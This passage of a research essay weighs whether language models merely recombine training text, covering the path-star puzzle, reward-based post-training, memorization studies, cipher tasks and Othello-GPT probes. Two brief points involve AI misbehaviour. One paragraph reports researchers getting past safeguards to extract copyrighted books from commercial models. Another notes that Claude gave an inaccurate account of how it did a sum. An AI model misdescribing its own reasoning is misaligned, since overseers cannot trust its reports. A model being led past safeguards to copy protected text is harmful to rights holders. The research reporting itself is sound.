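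*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) derives exponential decay from the assumptions that a model's internal state has limited precision and that each step adds some uncertainty. But it finds that splitting a run into segments, with a reset between them, keeps the uncertainty from building up. The theorem applies to a long, uninterrupted run, whereas most products for long tasks constantly interrupt the model to run a test or read a file.

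The formula pⁿ is useful as a warning about unchecked output, but it doesn't predict well how long a particular system can work before it fails. That depends on how the system's errors occur over long tasks, which we can only learn by measuring them.

### A path that training fails to teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan are concerned that, for some tasks, training never produces an accurate next-token predictor. They think this problem is deeper than compounding errors, and that critics who worry about compounding have missed it. The compounding argument assumes a model that is nearly always right about the next token but occasionally slips. Such a model may have learned a good plan, which software that checks and retries could recover.

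They designed a small puzzle to demonstrate this. Several chains of numbered points run outward from a single starting point, like the arms of a star. The model sees all the links in random order, for example

2→8, 7→3, 9→4, 5→2, 7→5, 3→9,

along with the start, 7, and the goal, 8. It has to write the path from start to goal, which is 7, 5, 2, 8. The only difficulty is the first step, because 7 leads to both 3 and 5. A person can solve the puzzle by working backwards: 8 comes after 2, 2 comes after 5, and 5 comes after 7.

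Ordinary training uses teacher forcing, in which a model predicts each token from the *correct* earlier tokens, even if it would have written something else. When the model predicts the 2, its input already includes "7, 5", so it only needs to find the link that starts with 5. It can get the 8 in a similar way. It soon learns this trick, and after that it learns nothing more from the later tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan name the trick after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof but was actually responding to involuntary cues from his trainer about when to stop.

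The first step is now the only one from which the model can learn to trace the path back from the goal, and this is very hard to learn from one token. Tracing back an arm of five links takes five operations in a row, and getting four of them right is no better than getting none right, since one mistake leads to an arbitrary point. With ten candidate operations at each stage, the model would have to find one combination out of 100,000 without any sign that it was getting closer. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under certain assumptions, that the time needed to learn from the first token alone grows exponentially with the number of operations.

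The experiments came out as the researchers predicted. They trained a small transformer, a pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs. All three models learned to fit their training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape and size, they chose an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about 20% of the time. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models almost always followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This is strong evidence that the models had learned only the trick.

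Two changes to the training helped. In one, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path from the models and made them predict all the points from the graph alone. This was too hard to learn on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones the models learned to solve new puzzles. They learned the points nearest the goal first. In the other, the models had to write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even models with no previous training learned this version.

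The backwards version matters most for the argument about parrots, because it is still next-token prediction, with the same kind of network and the same one-way output. The puzzle is hard because the answer has to begin with the token that depends on everything after it, while training supplies the rest. A model that could first write out the path backwards from the goal as working, and then reverse it, would face only the easy version. Bachmann and Nagarajan make this point, but doubt that working would help where nobody knows what it should look like.

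Later research has made the failure look narrower. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) attributed part of it to how the puzzle presents the graph. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) first reproduced the failure with new graphs throughout training, even on graphs with only nine points. It then tested small changes that were each enough for some models to learn the task. One change listed each arm's links in order, though still mixed in with those of other arms. Another hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens, a common way of adding noise to training data. When a token is hidden, the model has to trace back several links to predict the next point, so it practises part of what the first step requires.

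These fixes worked less well as the graphs grew. Frydenlund argues that this doesn't matter for his purpose, since one success with standard methods is enough to refute the claim that they can't solve the puzzle. He is right about the general claim, but some of the original worry about next-token training remains, because the method learned only small examples of a simple puzzle.

*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that standard transformers learned the puzzle perfectly when training also scored their predictions of the graph's description, not just the path. Some graphs were still too hard even with a large training budget. Pretraining normally scores every token of a document, so it is more favourable in this respect than the original experiments, which scored only the answer. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token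 Prediction* (2026), training small transformers to predict two tokens at once instead of one led them to work backwards from the goal.

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), a later paper that uses the same puzzle, calls it a "textbook adversarial example". That seems right, since the puzzle proves that next-token training can miss a simple solution but doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest it could happen with fiction. If novels open with a conflict, go on to a backstory and end with a resolution that uses the backstory, an author has to think of the backstory before writing the opening. A model might learn to write resolutions that fit what came before but never learn to prepare for them, and its plots would seem contrived. Frydenlund calls this conjecture unfounded or at least extremely limited.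 But he tested graphs, not stories, so his results weaken the analogy without showing how well models learn to plot.

### What "predicts" means after post-training

All of this concerns training on text that already exists. In pretraining, the aim is to make the following loss as small as possible:

L(θ) = − Σ log P_θ(x_i | x₁, ..., x_{i−1}),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and the sum runs over the tokens of a training text. By the chain rule, this sum equals −log P_θ(x₁, ..., x_n), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the text as a whole. It is therefore wrong to say that pretraining ignores everything beyond the next token. A model that minimized the loss perfectly would assign the right probability to every complete text, with all its long-range connections.

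No real model gets that far, and some errors that readers care about barely affect the loss. Suppose a story of 1,000 tokens ends with the heroine's name, and the model gives the right name a probability of 0.5 when it should be close to 1. This adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the loss for the whole story, or only 0.0007 per token. The model could reduce its loss as much by becoming slightly better at predicting commas. But when it writes such stories, half of them will end with the wrong name. That may help explain why, in the experiments by Deng and colleagues, larger versions of GPT-2 predicted words better without putting the sections of an article in a better order.

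When post-training scores whole answers, the aim is to make the expected reward as large as possible:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from P_θ(y | x).

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's whole answer, and R is a score. The score may come from a program that checks the result or from a second network trained on human judgments. E is the average over the answers the model might give. If the wrong name spoils the story, R can be zero. Developers usually also penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

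The score for the answer then changes the probabilities of its individual tokens. In the simplest method, the parameters move in the direction

E[R(x, y) × Σ ∇ log P_θ(y_i | x, y₁, ..., y_{i−1})],

where ∇ log P_θ(...) is the change in parameters that would make that token more probable. The same R multiplies every term, so the first token of an answer becomes more or less likely because of how the answer turned out five hundred tokens later.

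For example, a pretrained model might start its answer to a sum with a number 80% of the time and with "Let's work it out" the other 20%, because that is how people write on the web. Suppose the immediate answers are right 40% of the time and the worked ones 90%. The model is then right 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 50%, of the time. Training with a reward for correct answers would make "Let's" a more probable first word because it leads to more correct answers, even though it is no more common in the training text. If the model always began that way, it would be right 90% of the time.

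Post-training changes what it means to say that a model "just predicts the next token". A weather forecast of a 70% chance of rain is good if it rains on about 70% of such days. Before post-training, the model's probability of 0.7 for "an" is a forecast in the same sense, and we can check it against what people write. After post-training, there may be no body of text that the probabilities are supposed to match. We can still say that the model predicts its own next token, but we could also say that a chess program predicts its own next move, and we would learn nothing about how well it plays. The model does output one token at a time, but that never limited the content of what it writes, and predicting the next token is no longer the whole of its training.

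LeCun would accept part of this. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that training on human preferences already involves a function that separates good answers from bad ones, and complained that developers use it only in training. He wants systems that, when asked a question, search for a good answer in an abstract form and then turn it into words. He expected such systems to look very different from today's language models. Some assistants have since begun to do part of this search by writing out and revising their working, though they still generate tokens in order. LeCun would probably call this a wasteful way to search, which is how he described generating many answers and keeping the best.

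A reward on whole answers doesn't remove every difficulty. In the star puzzle, a model that had to name the first step immediately would be rewarded for one guess in *d*, where *d* is the number of arms. It could no longer rely on seeing the correct path, but the reward still wouldn't show which intermediate operations it had got right. A reward also covers only as much text as the developers score. If they score each reply on its own, a model loses no reward in training when a reply contradicts one it gives two hundred messages later.

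## How much of the output is copied or recombined from training text

To test the claim that a language model stitches together sequences it has observed, researchers have to choose a sequence length and search the training text for matches. Verbatim copying means reproducing training text word for word, as when a model asked for a common software licence prints it in full. Recombination means joining pieces of the training text into a whole that doesn't appear there. For example, a model might write a birthday poem for a plumber by joining a stock birthday rhyme to phrases from plumbing adverts. Generalization means handling a case that the training text doesn't contain. If a model correctly adds two thirty-digit numbers that nobody has added before, it can't have copied the sum, and joining pieces of other sums would almost always give the wrong digits.

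Searching the training text can find copied passages, but it is much worse at distinguishing recombination from generalization, because both produce new long sequences from short ones that already appear in the text.

### Matches in everyday text

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues compared model output with training text in *How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (2023), an early study that used a set of tests called RAVEN. Merrill, Smith and Elazar (2024) used a faster search tool and a family of open models called Pythia. Most companies don't disclose what their chatbots trained on, so *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) and *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) searched large collections of web text instead. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina,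 Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used three models whose developers have published all the training text.

| Study | Models | Text searched | What counts as a match | Human comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues | GPT-2 and smaller networks | Each model's training text | Word sequences of any length | Similar text held back from training | Short sequences were less often new than in human text, long ones at least as often |
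| Merrill, Smith and Elazar | Pythia | The Pile, Pythia's training text | Token sequences of any length | Human-written text | Sequences of more than four tokens were less often new than in human text, shorter ones more often |
| Aerni and colleagues | Versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 and 3.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 | 10 terabytes of web text | At least 50 characters in a row | Stories and explanations from Reddit, film reviews | 7% to 15% of the models' text lay inside matches; the median human text had none |
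| Lu and colleagues | GPT-3, ChatGPT, Llama 2 Chat and two others | 900 million web documents | Word sequences of many lengths | Published novels, poems and speeches | Human writers scored 66.2% higher for originality |
| Barmina and colleagues | OLMo 3 32B and two smaller models | Each model's training text, about 6 trillion tokens for OLMo 3 | The longest match in each output | None | With ordinary sentences as prompts, the longest match averaged 13 to 18 tokens |

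The two older studies reached different conclusions about which sequences are less original in model output than in human writing. They used different models and training texts. Model size may be part of the explanation, since Merrill, Smith and Elazar found that larger models produced less new text. Merrill, Smith and Elazar and the 2024 studies of chatbots all found that models reuse medium-length wording more than people do.

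Fifty characters is only eight or nine words. Some of the matches that Aerni and colleagues found were distinctive, such as half a sentence about microwaves found on a handful of web pages. Others were phrases anyone might write, like "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Long matches were rare. About 2.5% of the models' texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Some of the overlap clearly came from memorization, since news articles about events from before a model's training cutoff overlapped with the web almost twice as much as articles about later events.

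Plagiarism by some reviewers raised the average overlap for human-written film reviews to more than 7%, an effect the median doesn't show. Aerni and colleagues checked 135 reviews that were at least 80% identical to text online, and 101 of them copied older reviews from the same site.

Lu and colleagues compare the way a model composes text to a DJ's remix. For a text x and a length n, they calculate uniq(x, n), the share of words that lie outside every matching sequence of n or more words. They then add up the shares over a range of lengths, starting from some minimum L:

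Creativity Index = Σ uniq(x, n), for n ≥ L.

The human sample includes Hemingway and Dickens, so the 66.2% gap between human and model originality scores is weak evidence of how chatbots compare with ordinary writers. More surprisingly, training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by 30.1% on average, even though it doesn't reward a model for matching web text. This may be because people who rate answers like familiar phrasing.

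Barmina and colleagues sampled continuations of up to 256 tokens. The longest match with the training text was typically 13 to 18 tokens, or roughly ten to fourteen words, and at most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of 50 tokens or more. Without a prompt, the models usually reproduced about as much as when given the opening of a training document, though most of it was licences, code and templates. It is hard to say how remarkable a match of ten to fourteen words is without a human comparison, because a person's email might well share that many with six trillion tokens of text.

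### Why matches are hard to interpret

Output that matches training text may not be copied from it, since there are only so many sensible ways to write, for example, a short function. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026), OLMo 3 32B completed 1.6% of the Python functions from one dataset almost word for word. A reference model, included to show what a model might write without having memorized the function, did so for 1.2%.

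Even when a model has copied text from its training data, the copying may explain only part of its answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows users which parts of an OLMo model's answer appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data. When one of these models solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, the tool found a step of the solution in the post-training data. The step calculates that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten. The model may have memorized that line, but it still had to produce it for a problem that required that calculation. Liu and colleagues caution that a matching document didn't necessarily cause the output.

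Searches for exact matches also miss copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace did poorly at finding the source of code longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed the variables, because each new name breaks up the match. Paraphrasing hides copies in prose in a similar way. When Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases as matches, the gap between novelists and models grew from 52.2% to 102.5%.

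Given these errors in both directions, the searches support a modest version of the claim that language models stitch together pieces of their training text. Chatbots reuse stock wording more than people do, mostly a few words at a time, and copy long passages only occasionally in normal use.

### Books that a model knows by heart

Some models can nevertheless reproduce entire books. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, by multiplying the probabilities of each token given the text before it. Even if every token had a probability of 90%, the result would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as memorized if its probability was at least 0.1%. To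 check that this threshold wasn't too low, they tested a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, no passage in it had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion.

Most models had memorized little or nothing of most books, but by this test Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It had memorized less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, and only about 0.6% of passages across the whole collection of nearly 200,000 books. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between the two novels, because websites quote famous books repeatedly. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy, argues that people overstate the danger of verbatim copying, because extracting a passage usually requires that it occurred several times in training.

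Cooper and colleagues then gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and let it continue. It reproduced all 304 pages of *Harry Potter* almost perfectly, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Their program added the next chapter heading whenever the model stopped.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers recovered 95.8% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 76.8% of the same book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok continued the text on request, but the researchers first had to get past safeguards in the other two. Each figure comes from the settings that worked best for that model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. The researchers tried eleven copyrighted books in all,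 and most attempts recovered 10% or less.

The Llama experiment matters for long-horizon coherence because the context window held at most 3,000 tokens, less than ten pages. By the middle of the book, the opening was no longer in the window, yet the characters kept their names and the ending fitted the beginning. J. K. Rowling had made the story consistent, and the model's parameters stored the result. The machine produced hundreds of coherent pages by parroting, much like Ned Block's imaginary machine with its list of conversations. But this works only for texts that already exist, so it can't give a user a story about the family she has just described.

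### Familiar and unfamiliar versions of a task

Researchers can also look for dependence on the training text without searching it. If a model has learned a general procedure, its accuracy shouldn't depend much on whether the answer resembles text that people usually write.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The rule is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely strings of words. It also did better with a shift of thirteen than with a shift of twelve, which is over a hundred times less common on the web. It decoded one shift-of-twelve message as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned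 from the beginning."

A similar contrast appeared in arithmetic. GPT-4 could multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

These failures don't show that GPT-4 had only memorized decoded messages. A system that relied only on memorization would score close to zero on strings of words that nobody had written before. If a message has forty letters and the errors are independent, decoding 13% of messages perfectly takes about 95% accuracy on each letter, and decoding 51% takes about 98%. The apocalypse example suggests that the errors weren't always independent. GPT-4 seems to have combined an imperfect procedure with a strong tendency towards likely sentences, as people do when they read smudged handwriting.

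OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that writes out its working before it answers, closed part of the gap. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) reported in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%. But a gap reappeared when the researchers made two of the tasks harder. On ciphers, o1-preview decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. Both scores are much higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them is no smaller.

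McCoy and colleagues suggest letting language models run code, so that probability would no longer affect the decoding itself. Many assistants can now run code. The model would still have to write the correct program, and the harness that runs it would deserve part of the credit.

Models show a similar weakness on altered school problems. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added irrelevant details to arithmetic word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, with smaller losses for stronger models such as o1-preview. This error suggests that the models relied on the usual pattern of such problems, in which every number matters. Schoolchildren also learn to rely on this pattern and can make the same mistake.

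Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) use the term "Potemkin understanding" for a model that explains a concept correctly but can't use it. GPT-4o described an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. The seven models they tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, gave correct definitions about 94% of the time but often failed to recognize or produce examples. This fits the parrot description well, because definitions of common concepts are widespread on the web. Rhyme is a slightly unfair test, though, because a model receives words as tokens, without their sound.

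*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) made a related comparison using physics concepts such as gravity. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking described the concepts well in words, but scored about 40 percentage points below people at recognizing the same concepts in grid patterns. Giving the models examples in the grid format, or extra training on it, helped little, which suggests that the gap was not mainly due to an unfamiliar format. The result is good evidence that knowledge learned from text may not carry over to another form, but weaker evidence that the models only repeated phrases, since a person could also know a lot about gravity and be bad at grid puzzles.

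All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The results for o1-preview suggest that training on reasoning reduces dependence on familiar text without removing it. Later models' successes in research mathematics don't show whether those models would still do worse on an unlikely message than on a likely one.

### Whether a new result can refute the remix

A truly open problem has no solution for a model to copy. The machine-checked proofs that OpenAI published in August 2026 are therefore strong evidence against the claim that models only repeat whole answers. They are weaker evidence that the ideas in the proofs were new, since experts traced some of those ideas to recent papers.

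People can also easily mistake a solved problem for an open one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in the existing literature, which was useful, but it hadn't produced new ones.

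If "stitching" means remixing, even a discovery that owes nothing to recent papers wouldn't refute the claim that language models stitch together training text. Every proof uses familiar words, known theorems and standard moves, so a defender of the claim can always describe it as old pieces in a new order. But that description also fits every proof by a human mathematician. If the pieces can be arbitrarily short and the rules for joining them arbitrarily complex, no output could count against the claim.

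The claim that a model only recombines its training text can be tested only if it limits what counts as a piece or how the model may join pieces. For example, if the model depends on pieces it has seen, it should do worse where those pieces are rare, even when the task is no harder. The cipher experiments found this pattern. A stricter experiment would remove from the training text every example of a cipher that shifts each letter by twelve places, train a model on the rest and then ask it to decode messages in that cipher. If the model did as well with a shift of twelve as with the common shift of thirteen, and as well with nonsense as with ordinary sentences, it would be hard to maintain that it was joining sequences it had seen. Someone could still say that it was recombining letters of the alphabet, but that description would also fit a program that applies the rule.

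Remixing short pieces of training text is a poor explanation of coherence in new text. If a model built a 10,000-word story from ten-word pieces, it would have to join about a thousand of them, and nothing in the pieces would keep the story consistent. For example, the training text could as easily supply a phrase that gives the heroine a sister as one that makes her an only child. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues noticed that GPT-2's new sentences were usually grammatical but fairly often contradicted themselves, as one would expect if the pieces fit together only locally. A model that avoids such contradictions for thousands of words must somehow choose words that agree with the story so far, and searching the training text cannot show how it does this.

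## What models represent internally: the situation described and the words to come

Researchers can investigate how a model keeps a new story consistent by examining its internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes for each token. Searching the training text can't answer that question. If a story says that Anna moved her keys from the drawer to a box, some pattern in those numbers might represent where the keys are now. If researchers found such a pattern and showed that the model's text depends on it, that would count against Bender and colleagues' claim that such text isn't grounded in "any model of the world".

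*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the current state of whatever produced the text, a working definition that researchers in this field increasingly share. By this definition, a model of Anna's flat only has to represent where things are. It doesn't have to simulate what happens next, as a "world model" usually does in research on systems that learn by acting.

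### What probes and interventions can prove

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one fact from a model's activity. To build one for the location of Anna's keys, researchers would run the model on many stories in which the keys end up in various places and record its activity at the last token of each story. They would train the probe on some of these recordings and test it on the rest. If the probe's predictions are correct far more often than chance, the activity contains information about where the keys are.

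This result can be weaker than it sounds, because a powerful probe could find a record of the story in the activity and work out the location on its own. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, often allowing only a weighted sum of the activity values (a linear probe), and compare the results with those from an untrained network. Even with these precautions, a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, which could be a by-product with no effect on the model's output.

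A causal intervention tests whether the model uses the representation. Researchers change the activity until the probe reads "drawer", leave the story unchanged, and see whether the model now writes that Anna opens the drawer. If it does, the representation affects the text. But an edit that works in a few hundred stories doesn't prove that the model relies on the representation in every story, or that the representation is always accurate. A failed edit proves little, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

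### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer only on transcripts of games. Their network, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in its input indicates that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board. They trained one version on about 112,000 games by expert players and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

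The researchers first checked whether the network's most probable next move was legal. For the version trained on random games, that move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorization, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any of the games that start with it. This version's predictions were still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

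Next, they trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares at every layer. Probes with one extra layer of calculation misclassified only 1.7% at the best layer of the network. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on an untrained network, so the probe's own calculation explains little of its success.

Then they edited the board. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6. The researchers adjusted the network's activity x in small steps,

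x′ = x − α × ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's reading of the board, B′ is the same board with a black disc on E6, L measures how far the reading is from B′, and α sets the size of the step. In other words, they pushed the activity in whatever direction made the probe more likely to report a black disc. They repeated this in each later layer, which could otherwise have restored the white disc from activity they hadn't changed. The transcript of the game stayed the same.

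A black disc on E6 makes some moves legal and others illegal. The researchers compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board could never occur in a legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No transcript leads to such a board, so the network can't have copied its moves from one. For one small network, these results show that the representation exists and that the output depends on it, which are the two conditions for refuting the claim that it has no world model.

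*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, rather than by its colour. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes could recover the board state, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to change the model's representation of it. A probe may therefore find nothing because it was trained on the wrong description. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned very similar representations of the board.

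### Programs and hidden states

A computer program is closer to language than a list of moves is, because it has a meaning that researchers can state exactly. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, used Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. Each of their 500,000 training texts contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids, and a program that turned each starting grid into its result. The texts never showed the grids partway through the program.

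After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activity as it wrote, to read where the robot was at that point in the program, which way it faced and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The best probe scored 82.3%. A probe might manage this by working out the robot's state from a record of the program's text, so they trained new probes to read the state the robot would be in if the instructions meant something else. If the activity held only a record of the text, the new probes should have done as well as the original ones. They did worse, so the activity seems to reflect what the instructions actually do.

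Jin and Rinard call this an intervention, but they changed how the probe was trained and did not alter the model's activity. Their experiment shows that the information is present but doesn't show that the model used it to write the program. Their evidence that the model represents the robot's future states is weaker still. For the state two instructions ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, compared with 75.6% for simply assuming that the current state would stay the same. For the state one instruction ahead, that assumption scored higher than the probe.

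The Karel study bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a model could learn what code does from unit tests only if its developers had equipped it to interpret them. The pairs of grids are much like unit tests, and Jin and Rinard used an ordinary transformer with nothing added to interpret them.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked out in advance what a network should represent if it predicts well. They generated training text from small machines with hidden states. One simple example of such a machine writes a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. A reader who starts partway through has to work out where the machine is in its cycle. The reader's belief is a list of probabilities η, one for each hidden state, and each new token x changes it to

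η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the machine writes x and moves from one given state to another. The denominator, in which **1** is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reader has seen only "01". The machine must have just written its fixed 1, so the next digit is random and the one after that is certainly 0. If the reader has seen only "10", the 0 is equally likely to be the random digit or the fixed one. The next digit is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the digit after that is 0 only a quarter of the time. A network that represented only the next token's probabilities would represent both contexts identically, even though they lead to different predictions for the token after it.

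Transformers trained on text from such machines represented the difference. In one experiment, the researchers plotted the possible beliefs, which formed a fractal, and used linear regression to find the same fractal in the network's activity. This pattern emerged gradually during training and disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief went with which text. In another experiment, many beliefs shared a next-token prediction. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between beliefs (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (0.31).

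Training on the next token can therefore produce representations of more than the next token. But this evidence comes from reading the model's internal activity, so it has the same limit as the evidence from the Karel probes. The machines also had only a few hidden states, far fewer than even a short story has.

### Maps with holes in them

A model can have a representation that affects its output but is unreliable. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for routes through New York City, then checked whether the models' output fitted any coherent map. If two routes end at the same junction, the same continuations should be possible after both. A model trained on random routes scored 100% on this test when the researchers compared only the next turn, but 50% when they compared continuations as long as needed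 to tell junctions apart. The model could therefore get nearly every turn right without having a consistent map.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello-GPT. In one, they forced detours by replacing a move the network had predicted with a different legal one. The results differed sharply between the two training sets:

| Version of Othello-GPT | Illegal predictions | Squares the best probe misread | After forced detours |
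|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 25.4% | No result |
| Trained on expert games | 5.17% | 9.4% | Failed immediately |
| Trained on random legal games | 0.01% | 1.7% | Near-perfect games |

If the network makes the same errors as the probe, the version trained on expert games is wrong about roughly six squares on each board. That may be accurate enough for positions that experts reach, but a detour takes the game away from those positions. There were also almost 180 times as many random games as expert ones, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the variety of the games and how much from their number.

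Detours resemble conversation more closely than undisturbed games do, because people who talk to a chatbot change plans, correct earlier statements and ask unexpected questions. A representation that is accurate only on familiar paths would fail at those points.

Vafa and colleagues returned to the question in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), training a transformer on the paths of planets around their suns. Its predictions became highly accurate. They then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of new information. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, whereas a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have tended towards the right forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which tries to explain the failure, notes that it persisted in a network the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens.

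The experiment shows that a network can predict well without learning the underlying law. Johannes Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without a theory of force, and he still had a model of the solar system. By the definition in *MetaOthello*, a world model has to capture the current state, such as where the planets are and how fast they are moving, and a network could do that even if it had learned the wrong law of force. The state also matters more than the laws for keeping a story consistent, because a writer needs to remember that Anna dropped a glass but doesn't need to calculate its fall.

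A different criticism is that Othello-GPT may not compute its board in the tidy, program-like way some people expect of a world model. Researchers who reverse-engineered the network in 2024 found many separate rules, each handling a small part of the board. Their best guess was that the network had learned only this "bag of heuristics", although they couldn't exclude a single compact procedure alongside it. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and can't loop through the board as a program would, so a large collection of local rules may be close to the best it can do.

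The editing experiment is still valid, because the rules produce a representation of the board and the network's moves depend on it, but the discovery makes the result less general. If each rule covers only certain arrangements of discs, the representation will be wrong wherever no rule applies, and a high average score could hide these errors. Neither "haphazardly stitching together" nor "understanding the rules of Othello" describes such a network well.

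### From games to language

Unlike Othello-GPT, which handles only Othello, a language model trained on the web has to deal with everything people write about. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 study that tested two language models on short artificial texts and found that their activity encoded the situation described, at least weakly. Anthropic, which has full access to its own models, has studied large models in more detail.

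In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They approximated the model with a second network whose units, called features, mostly respond to recognizable things, such as a place or a kind of word. Features for Texas became active between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorized sentence about Dallas and Austin couldn't explain that change. However, the researchers also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas.

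The same team studied how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough total, and another looked up that a 6 and a 9 give a final 5. Combining the two gave 95. A feature for this lookup was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in citations, where the model had to add a journal's volume number to its founding year. The phrase "probabilistic information" doesn't describe this mixture of memorization and calculation very well. When asked how it had found the answer, the model wrote that it had carried the one, the method taught in school. A model's description of its own workings is therefore poor evidence of how it works.

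A later study from Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, searched for internal states that a model could put into words. For each word in the vocabulary that is a single token, it finds a direction in the activity that makes the word more likely, now or later. The method averages over positions and a thousand different texts,

J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t], with t′ ≥ t,

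where h_t is the activity at position t in some middle layer and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The averaging separates a general readiness to produce a word from the use of that word in one sentence.

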